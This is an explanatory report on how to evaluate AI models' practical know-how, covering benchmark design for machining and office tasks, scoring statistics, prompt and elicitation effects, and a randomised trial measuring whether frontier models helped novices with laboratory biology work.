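Stopping to ask is sometimes the best answer. If scrapping a part costs $200 and calling the designer costs $10, calling is cheaper on average whenever the chance of being wrong is above 5 per cent.

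A score that counts only hesitation can reward a model for committing readily, even to wrong answers. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, measured how often a model had the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision. Often the model identified the deciding test result and then listed several treatments side by side. The rate of such failures was 9.1 per cent for Qwen 3.6-Plus and 3.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but Gemini's rate was lower only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

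### Several plans can be right

It is better to check whether a plan achieves the purpose of a step than whether it uses a particular tool. Requiring a live centre, for example, would fail a machinist who cuts the pin in one pass from thick bar. The check should instead require that something keep the pin from bending by more than 0.01 mm during the final cut, because a bend of that size would change its diameter by 0.02 mm. The machinist can do this by using a live centre, starting with thick bar, or pushing the bar out a little at a time. Further checks can depend on the method chosen, so a plan with a live centre must also include drilling a hole for it.

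Several machinists should plan each part before anyone writes the answer key. If one of their plans makes a good part but fails a check, the check is wrong. When one omission causes five later failures, as Andy found with missing tailstock support, the marker should count the omission once.

### KWBench and unprompted recognition

The largest test of whether models notice the problem uses office work. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests models on 223 professional tasks, 185 from real incidents and 38 from older benchmarks. The model gets raw documents and a request for a piece of work, but isn't told what kind of problem it is.

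In one task, a company pays its developers for finding bugs, and the number found has risen by 316 per cent. The scheme is paying them to create bugs. The developers who wrote the code found 67 per cent of its bugs themselves, mostly in the last week of each cycle. Every model praised the scheme, and none mentioned this pattern.

Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria. Five are mandatory and mainly test whether the answer avoids the expected mistake. An answer that fails any of them gets zero. Otherwise its score is

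0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares it meets of two further sets of five, for thoroughness and for excellence. A language model judges each criterion separately.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing all the mandatory criteria on 61 of 219 tasks (27.9 per cent). GPT-5.4 did so on 21.1 per cent. On the tasks where Opus 4.6 scored zero, it met about 60 per cent of the criteria for thoroughness, so a plain average across all criteria would have given it substantial credit for tasks it failed.

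The 27.9 per cent may be less bad than it sounds, because an answer has to meet five criteria at once. A model that met each one 77 per cent of the time, independently, would score about the same. The judge's errors also add up. If it wrongly failed one criterion in twenty, 23 per cent of perfect answers would score zero. Maloo used a single judge and does not report how reliable it was.

The figure also measures more than recognition. Maloo classes 105 of the tasks as ordinary professional work, such as research planning and financial analysis. He says the models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly, but he didn't run the tasks with hints, so the models might have failed some of them even if they had been told what the problem was.

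Some mandatory criteria are also debatable. In one task, a chief executive must choose between a 40 per cent pay cut for everyone and targeted layoffs, and only answers that choose layoffs can pass. Practitioners reviewed the tasks for realism, but none took the test, so nobody knows how many experienced managers would score zero. Stronger models have also come out since.

### What carries over to physical work

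Maloo's way of preparing the documents would suit a workshop test. He replaced notes that gave the answer away, such as a contract term labelled "Surprisingly loose", with the bare facts, and rewrote lines that stood out from the text around them. A machining question should likewise present the forbidden centre hole as an ordinary note among the others on the drawing. Maloo also kept every necessary fact, which matters even more for physical work because one missing length can make a question unanswerable.

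Writers of other tests can also base mandatory checks on predicted mistakes, because people who disagree about the best way to turn a pin can still agree that a drill can't pass through a collet block.

KWBench scores are weak evidence of what a model knows about machining, because most of the benchmark's hard tasks depend on what other people want or are hiding, and machining a brass rod does not. Physical work also allows a better answer key, because a machinist can turn the pin both ways and measure the results, while nobody can rerun the company with the pay cut.

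### Hints and capability elicitation

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six prompts. The model scored 0 per cent when given only the question. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85 per cent. Describing the user's car and where it was parked raised it to only 30 per cent, even though this comes closer to giving the answer away.

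*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, tested the same instruction on a newer model, Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 100 per cent with the instruction alone, but 0 and 30 per cent when the instruction was inside each of two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products.

If the correct answer is always "drive", a test can't show whether an instruction improves a model's judgement or only makes it more cautious. Li and colleagues tested four instructions on paired questions, one with the constraint and one without. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal hardly changed its answers when the constraint applied, but made it apply nonexistent constraints 5 percentage points more often. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the key resource was missing raised its rate of the same error by 31 percentage points.

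Giving the model no help would be the opposite mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends doing capability elicitation well to avoid underestimating models. Capability elicitation means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model's best performance. In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one model scored 0.08 per cent on a mathematics test when its answers were limited to eight tokens, and 93.18 per cent when the limit was 1,024.

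A model's score also depends on the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that comparing two models is misleading if each runs in a different team's software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence that on some tasks the choice of software affects results more than a change of model version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used large compute budgets but only one simple set-up, so it treats its results as a lower bound.

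Elicitation and hinting can be hard to tell apart. A workable rule is that help is fair if it would suit any job in the trade. Plenty of time, a calculator, a drawing viewer and the instruction "check your plan before you submit it" all qualify, but "watch out for bending" doesn't, because it's relevant only to some jobs.

If a test allows several attempts at a task, the report should also give the success rate for a single attempt. A model that gets a plan right 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one good plan in five attempts, but that is useful only if somebody can pick out the good one.

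### Misread drawings

Misreading spoiled many plans for the brass part. To separate this kind of error from poor reasoning, the tester can give the model each part twice, once as a drawing and once as a full text description or an exact three-dimensional file. If a model plans 40 per cent of the parts correctly from drawings and 70 per cent from descriptions, much of its difficulty is in reading the drawings.

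The tester can also ask the model for a list of features before asking for the plan. KWBench reserves one mandatory criterion per task for facts stated in the documents, so that failing it shows the model missed those facts.

A model can also fail a question because it lacks context rather than knowledge. De Silva and colleagues normally included a short description of the equipment in each question. When they removed it, three models' scores fell by 8.6 to 10.2 points.

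### Published answers

The KWBench tasks are online, as is Karvonen's plan for the brass part, so a future high score will be hard to interpret. A tester can publish a few sample questions, keep the rest private and write new ones each year. If a model gets 90 per cent on the published questions and 60 per cent on new ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the published answers.

Paired questions give some protection against memorised answers. A model that has memorised "drive" from the discussion of the car wash will still fail the question about the gift card. In the pin question, the writer can shorten the pin from 60 mm to 15 mm, so that a memorised plan with a live centre is no longer the best one.

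### Choosing the people to compare with

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models in chemistry and biology, a report with an expert baseline should state the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting. How much this result means depends on whether the experts had done those procedures themselves, since someone with a PhD in chemistry may never have grown bacteria.

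A machinist who makes engine blocks may seldom turn a 6 mm pin, so the human baseline for a question about that task should come from people who do such work regularly. They should have the same drawing, time and reference books as the model, and should not have helped write the answer key. Testing a second group from related trades would show how specialised the knowledge is.

### When the experts disagree

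De Silva and colleagues used weighted kappa to measure how well the five experts who rated a model's explanations agreed:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one expert gave an explanation i points while the other gave it j. Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance, given how each of them usually scores. Large disagreements count more because the difference in points is squared. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

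Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.22 to 0.28. De Silva et al. call this moderate, but it would only be "fair" on the scale they use elsewhere in the paper. They attribute most of the spread to one expert who rated differently from the others.

Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree. Suppose two experts each approve 90 per cent of a model's explanations. They would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 86 per cent of the time, the simple version of kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. Most of the ratings in DiagnosticIQ were favourable, so its low kappa partly reflects this effect. With a kappa this low, the ratings are still a poor basis for telling a good explanation from a slightly better one.

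The tester should settle such disagreements by asking both sides for their reasons, rather than by averaging the answers or dropping the outlier, who may be the only person to have scrapped that part. Two machinists who disagree about a tailstock may be picturing different lathes, and the tester should then name the lathe in the question. If they still disagree, someone can try both methods. If that is too expensive, the answer key should accept either answer.

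### How many independent questions are there?

DiagnosticIQ's 118 rules produce 5,180 questions that ask for the right cause, or about 44 per rule. A model that understands a rule tends to get most of its questions right, so the 44 answers carry less information than 44 answers about different rules. The usual correction divides the number of questions by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of questions per rule and r is the correlation between answers to questions from the same rule. De Silva and colleagues report an r of 0.896, which gives 1 + 43 × 0.896, or about 39.5. Dividing 5,180 by 39.5 leaves about 130 independent questions. For a model that scores 75 per cent, the margin of error grows from 1.2 points either way to about 7.4.

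That correction is probably too harsh. If the correlation were near 0.9, a model would get nearly every rule entirely right or entirely wrong, but only 7.3 per cent of the results for individual rules were that extreme. The spread in accuracy from rule to rule implies a correlation nearer 0.25, which leaves roughly 440 independent questions. De Silva et al. also calculated margins of error directly from the rules, and these were 3.2 times as wide as the uncorrected ones, which implies about 500 independent questions. All of these estimates put the number of independent questions at less than a tenth of the benchmark's total.

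Adding a new rule to a test therefore gives more information than adding another question about an old one. If the correlation between questions on the same rule is 0.25, ten questions on each of 20 rules give as much information as about 62 independent questions, while one question on each of 200 rules gives as much as 200. Likewise, asking three questions about each pin or pump doesn't turn 20 rules into 60 independent results.

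A test of 20 rules can reveal a large gap between reciting rules and using them, but it can't rank similar models. If a model uses 11 of the 20, its true rate could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. Narrowing that range to about 7 points either way would take about 200 rules. PUFF's 55 rules took just under 50 hours of a physiologist's time, so at that pace 200 would take about 180 hours.

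## Does a model's advice help a beginner do the work by hand?

Even with a perfect machining plan, someone still has to make the part, and a written test can't show how a model's advice affects that person's work. Researchers call this effect uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model's help than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers mostly use the word when asking whether the extra ability creates a danger, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable improvement. Here it means any improvement, whether or not it creates a danger.

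Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. If 5 per cent of people succeed alone and 10 per cent succeed with a model, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or twofold. The ratio sounds more impressive when both rates are low.

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. This tends to even out differences in talent and experience between large groups, but when the groups are small or very few people succeed, one group can still end up with more of the able people by chance.

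### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The main evidence on manual work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site wanted to know whether models could help an untrained person misuse biology, so its five tasks represented the main skills involved in building a virus from a genetic sequence, with low-risk substitutes for anything dangerous.

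The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all now old. The companies' safety filters were off.

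Participants received a goal for each task, safety training and an equipped laboratory, but no method. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. They could read forums but could not post on them, email anyone or ask the staff for technical help. They were in roughly the same position as the British physicists who tried to build a laser from the papers alone, although the participants could also use YouTube.

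The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their results did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone measured them. The researchers had also registered the main outcome in advance, which was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. These are the success rates, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives task by task:

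| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, so the trial gave no sign that models helped beginners to finish. The models' best result was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without (P = 0.059). If the models made no difference, a lead at least this large for the model group would occur by chance about six times in a hundred, which is just above the usual threshold of five for statistical significance.

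Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, with 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeding against 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. They also used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and gives roughly half the P value of a test for a difference in either direction. The improvement in cell culture is therefore probable but not established.

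### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Nine completions are too few to say much about a moderate effect. If two more people in the model group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent, against 6.6 per cent in the other group. Five people in the other group finished, so about 13 in the model group would have had to finish, more than two and a half times the rate, to show a statistically significant benefit.

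Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of beginners would finish without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and at those rates a trial of this size had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the completion rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds from 6.6 per cent means that 12.3 per cent finish, so the trial would probably have missed a model that nearly doubled the number of beginners who completed the work.

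The completion rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

A few able people also had a large influence on the result. In the internet group, 18 per cent succeeded at cloning and 12 per cent at virus production. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, only about 2 per cent would have managed both. But 6.6 per cent managed both and cell culture as well, which suggests that the same few people did well at everything. Random assignment can easily put one or two more such people in one group than in the other.

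An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had this problem more severely. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten beginners attempt laboratory work lasting several days, some with a model and some without. Those with a model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the model sometimes delayed them. Ten people were too few to settle the question, because with five in each group, even four successes against one would occur by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

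### How far people got

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group did better on 21 steps, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site divides the work differently in its own summary, where the model group did better on 16 of 17 steps.

This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. If a few more people in one group start a task, that group can stay ahead at every step. More people in the model group did start the tasks, so the models may have helped mainly with working out how to begin. In a statistical analysis that treated each person's furthest step as a single result, the probability that models helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

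The researchers then combined the success rates from all five tasks. Their method assumes that the models have somewhat similar effects on different tasks, so results from a task with many successes, such as cell culture, help estimate the effect on tasks with few. It also allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that a model would multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the true multiplier is above 1 is 85.5 per cent.

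This pooled figure is more informative than the main result, but it depends on the tasks being alike. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio is 0.79 but the pooled estimate is 1.32, because the other data outweigh the nine completions. The researchers added the analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished. Five tasks are also a small basis for predicting a sixth. The estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a small or moderate one remains quite plausible.

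### The same models at a desk

Beginners gained much more from models of the same generation when the work was on paper or on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested people on eight sets of biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

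People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so people with a model were still wrong about five times in six. The objection is fair, although many of the questions had several correct options, which tends to keep scores low. The published figure of 4.16 is not simply the ratio of the two rates, which is 3.4.

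Experts had scores on four of the problem sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The experts had no models and 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices often had much longer, so the comparison doesn't show that a model turns a beginner into an expert, even at desk work.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help. The novices' answers therefore missed some of the information the models could have provided, even though the novices only had to write it down. Laboratory work has more steps at which a novice can fail to get that information or use it correctly.

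The range for laboratory work ends at 2.62, and the range for desk work starts at 2.63. The two figures measure different things, so the lack of overlap proves little by itself. But a reader who knew only the desk results would have expected the model to help far more in the laboratory than it did.

### What the forecasters expected

Many people had expected more. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The figures below are each group's median forecast for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

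| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The 30 biosecurity experts were between the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the actual completion rates, but they predicted the smallest relative benefit from the models, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate. Their main mistake was expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed without a model, over four times as many as did.

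Collins's idea of relational tacit knowledge suggests a possible reason. Experts who overlook what a learner needs to be told may also underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference from the other groups could be partly noise. It may also reflect inexperience at forecasting.

### Was the missing knowledge in the hands?

The obvious explanation for the gap between desk and laboratory results is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge that no text could give them. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn their trade like plumbers or surgeons, by watching an experienced person and failing repeatedly under supervision. On this view, a better source of instructions helps beginners only a little, because a lack of instructions was never what held them back.

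Participants' opinions give this some support. People in both groups called YouTube helpful more often than any other resource, including any single model. A video can show how fast someone moves or what a healthy sample looks like, which a written answer conveys poorly. Over the eight weeks, the model group also became less convinced that models helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

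But the survey measured what people thought had helped, and it favored YouTube because participants could switch between models from three companies, which split the models' votes. Participants used models more often than any single website. YouTube's popularity also doesn't show that the knowledge was impossible to put into words. A video can convey relational knowledge that nobody bothered to write down, such as where the laser builders should have put their capacitor.

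The cell culture results count against the strongest version of the argument. Biologists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep samples sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the beginners succeeded with neither a mentor nor a model. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, but they had assumed 53 per cent, almost exactly what happened, when calculating how many participants they needed. The result is therefore surprising only compared with what people generally believe about the task.

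Measuring liquids, the most basic manual skill in the trial, followed a similar pattern. So few people met the standard at first that the researchers added an easier standard for moving on, starting on the second day. By the end, about 80 per cent of each group had met the original standard. They seem to have learned, by practising with a measurable result, what Olvera expects a mentor to teach. Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, may be quick to acquire by trying even if it can't be passed on in writing.

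A mentor could still be useful. The trial had no group with a teacher, so it didn't measure how much faster or better people would have learned from one. Success at cloning and virus production also remained rare after 156 hours in the laboratory.

### Was the advice wrong?

Participants can also fail by competently carrying out a bad plan. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task, in which participants had to choose components and a method before starting bench work. This choice required only a computer, so it should have suited a language model well.

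The notebooks showed that, of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 31 had the wrong components or the wrong method in their last attempt, and only 29 were following a plan that could have worked. In the original count, 56 of the 60 had chosen correctly but only 12 went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56, however, had asked for several items, only some of which were right.

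| | Number of people | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the model group | 77 | 16% |
| Credited with the right choice in the original count | 56 | 21% |
| Following a workable plan in their last attempt | 29 | 41% |

About half of those who requested materials failed at one of the five abilities, judging whether a plan is possible, before their manual skill could matter. Hong and colleagues also noticed that models often gave wrong answers in this task. People with models made their first requests sooner than people without, but were no quicker to make correct ones.

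Manual skill could still be part of the explanation under the revised count, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, because they had either got a good answer from a model or recognised a bad one. The others might have succeeded less than 41 per cent of the time even with the same plan. Cloning was only one of five tasks, and bad advice is a less likely reason for failure in another, cell culture, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions and the models seemed to help.

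In this case, a large part of the low success rate at the bench came from errors that a reader with the right training could have found in the written plan. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that language models lack tacit knowledge, the kind nobody can write down.

### Did people ask the right questions?

Another explanation is that the models could have given the right answers, but the participants did not elicit them. Questions in biology benchmarks usually come from experts, who use the correct terms and include the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant, recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that such a trial measures the combination of a model's ability and people's skill in using it. The result can therefore underestimate how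 much the same model could help a more practised user.

All participants had four hours of training in using models before they learned which group they were in. People in the model group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. About 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. (The count leaves out images sent to Claude, which the researchers could not recover.)

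Heavier use of the model, measured by the amount of text or the number of images, had no significant relationship with success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that using a model more simply produces better work. The evidence is weak, because the odds of success for heavier users could have been almost a third lower or nearly three times as high (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who are stuck also ask more questions, which can hide a real benefit from using the model.

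How people receive the advice may also matter. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) said they would like to talk to an assistant while their hands were busy, with diagrams on a screen. Most preferred that it stay in the background until asked and interrupt only for critical errors.

That preference makes sense for people who know their work, but it could be a poor fit for beginners. A chatbot that only answers questions relies on the user to notice problems. A beginner who doesn't notice that a sample looks wrong won't ask about it, even if the model could have given a good answer. Similarly, an apprentice machinist won't ask about a sound if he doesn't know it is a warning, and the model can't hear it.

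These explanations can all be true at once, and chance may also account for part of the gap. The strongest evidence comes from the reanalysis, which traces particular failures to particular bad plans. The evidence about manual skill and how people used the models is mostly indirect.

### Are beginners the right people to study?

Critics of the trial argue that it tested the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so may need help with only one or two steps. Models should therefore become useful to trained biologists before they become useful to beginners. If so, a trial with beginners would reveal the risk of misuse too late, because people with some training would already have been benefiting for some time.

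Two tests give some evidence that a model helps trained people with written work. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students biological planning tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a significant difference. Both tests covered only written plans, so they don't show whether a model also helps trained people do better at the bench.

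One reason to study beginners is that there are far more of them than experts, so a small improvement among beginners could matter more in total. Beginners are also easier to compare because they are fairly alike, whereas experts range from recent graduates to people with twenty years in a laboratory. Researchers could still study experts by having each one do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing each person's two results. They would have to vary the order, because people improve with practice.

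A study of practical knowledge can use beginners to test whether a model can replace a teacher, or trained people to test whether it can add to what a teacher has already taught them. The advice to support a long pin, for example, might keep a machinist from scrapping a part and still be nearly useless to an apprentice.

### Would newer models do better?

The trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 only in time for the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handled badly written prompts better. The researchers conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is based on the newer models' written answers, since no beginners used them at the bench.

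If all 60 people in the model group who requested materials for the cloning task had received a workable plan, and had succeeded as often as the 29 who had one, about 25 of the group's 77 people would have succeeded. That is 32 per cent, twice the actual rate and well above the internet group's 18 per cent. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 were probably more able than average. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and improving one task raises the overall completion rate only among people who can do the other two.

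*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 widely cited results on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44 per cent of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34 per cent had weakened. Those that disappeared were mostly failures of ability, such as inventing references. The tests covered what models write rather than what people do with it. The trial's result may already be out of date if bad plans were the main obstacle in the laboratory, but better answers will change less if the obstacle was manual skill or not knowing what to ask.

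The forecasters expected slow progress. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 per cent of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many participants were following plans that could not work. A trial of the same size would have little chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 per cent to 11, so a repeat would need more participants, easier tasks or more time.

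The author writing for METR recommends running such trials about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost 1.9 million dollars, which is between his cost estimates for two leading biology benchmarks (0.4 and 2.9 million). It took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Adding another model costs little once the participants and laboratory are in place, so one trial could compare several models if each group is large enough.

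## Can practical know-how be learned from text at all?

Many beginners in the laboratory trial were following bad plans, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes behind them. That improvement might continue, or it might stop at a limit set by what people have written down. The argument for a limit runs:

1. People pass on know-how through practice and talk.
2. They write down little of it.
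3. Language models learn from what people have written.
4. So language models lack most practical know-how.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that a model can't work out the missing know-how from what it has read.

### Why a machine shop leaves few records

Karvonen blames the failures with the brass part mainly on missing data. He compares machining with software and law. Programmers don't write down every thought, but they leave behind code and a history of changes to it, and lawyers leave contracts, all of which developers can use to train a model. A machinist leaves behind a part, and it is very hard to turn how the tool, the metal and the clamp behaved into data afterwards.

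Karvonen thinks machinists leave know-how unwritten because recording every consideration behind one setup would take too long and a mentor can teach the skill faster, not because they are keeping secrets. Some details are also hard to record by any means. He says a fingertip can easily feel a step of 0.001 inches (0.025 mm) that would be invisible on video, and that he often relied on touch to work out what had gone wrong.

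He also doubts that models can learn machining by trial and error, as they have learned much of programming. A computer can quickly check whether code passes its tests, but badly applied waterproofing may not cause rot until years later. Mistakes with machinery are also expensive. His own early mistakes caused thousands of dollars' worth of damage.

### Judgements that experts make in conversation

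Collins and Thorne instead attribute the gap to a lack of conversation. The paper that the gravitational-wave physicists ignored was by a physics professor and attacked the standard design of their detectors. Their reasons for ignoring it included the unfamiliar author and journal, the author's thin record, a circle of authors who cited one another, and the paper's resemblance to older attacks on relativity.

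A model with a search tool could check several of these points. Collins and Thorne accept that written sources might lead a model to similar criteria, but they argue that physicists must also know which strange ideas are worth considering. A filter that rejected whatever was rare in print would reject every new idea. Collins and Thorne report no test in which a model judged the paper.

A simpler program, the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server, faced a similar test in 2015. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that the screening accepted a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed to have found gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read the paper because Weber had lost his credibility, but nothing in its text revealed this. But Collins has since published the story, so a current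 model's training data may well include it.

### The game show after the apocalypse

In the three-door puzzle, one door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat and offers the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the version that ChatGPT failed in 2023, the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see where the car was.

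In April 2025 Collins and Thorne tested a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. All 20 models they tested gave answers in favor of switching, and none of the answers mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat to a car. Collins and Thorne also explained the original puzzle and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. They excluded four of the 14 replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all mentioned the value of the goat.

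A contestant who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one. Two of the ten people wrongly put the chance at 1/2. One person suggested taking the goat the host had already revealed, which would guarantee success if the rules allow it.

The comparison favoured the people because they had just heard the usual solution. When someone explains a puzzle and then asks it again in a new setting, the listener can guess that the setting matters. The question also leaves out what the contestant wants, so "switch" is wrong only on one reading.

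Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a larger test with clearer answers. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
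| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence for what Collins and Thorne call overshadowing. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar pattern with 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles.

The riddle results count against Collins and Thorne's further conclusion that models fail as soon as a question is of a kind nobody has discussed in writing. One of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 91 per cent of all the riddles correctly. Even if it solved every original, it must have solved about 82 per cent of the altered ones, slightly more than the people did. The models might also have scored higher with extended reasoning, which Fascendini and colleagues did not use.

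One of Collins's own trials is also hard to explain with the theory. After ChatGPT had learned to handle glass doors, he made the doors opaque again and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled this perfectly, though it should have failed if it had learned only the published answer about glass. Collins and Thorne say that how it succeeded "remains a puzzle".

### What shops have written down, and what a model can work out

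People have recorded more shop practice than the argument suggests, including the single deep cut that Karvonen learned from mentors. Videos also capture some of what prose leaves out. Karvonen explained each of the models' errors in a paragraph or two, which shows that much of what they lacked can be written down.

These records are still less complete than a programmer's. A forum post usually gives the machinist's conclusion without the failed attempts that led to it, whereas a software history often contains both the faulty code and the fix. Forum advice also conflicts, so a reader has to judge which advice suits the job.

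A model doesn't need a record of anything it can derive. The bending calculation, for example, leads to the deep cut without a mentor. The blog post *faking versus making* similarly describes AI's successes in mathematics as sudden connections that bring out something already implicit in the literature. Its author expects this to work less well in fields where authorities disagree and results get overturned.

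Machining can be learned partly from text. Physics explains why a thicker bar bends less, but not how rigid a particular worn lathe is or how much grease to leave on a sapphire crystal. Someone has to find those things out by trial or measurement and tell the model.

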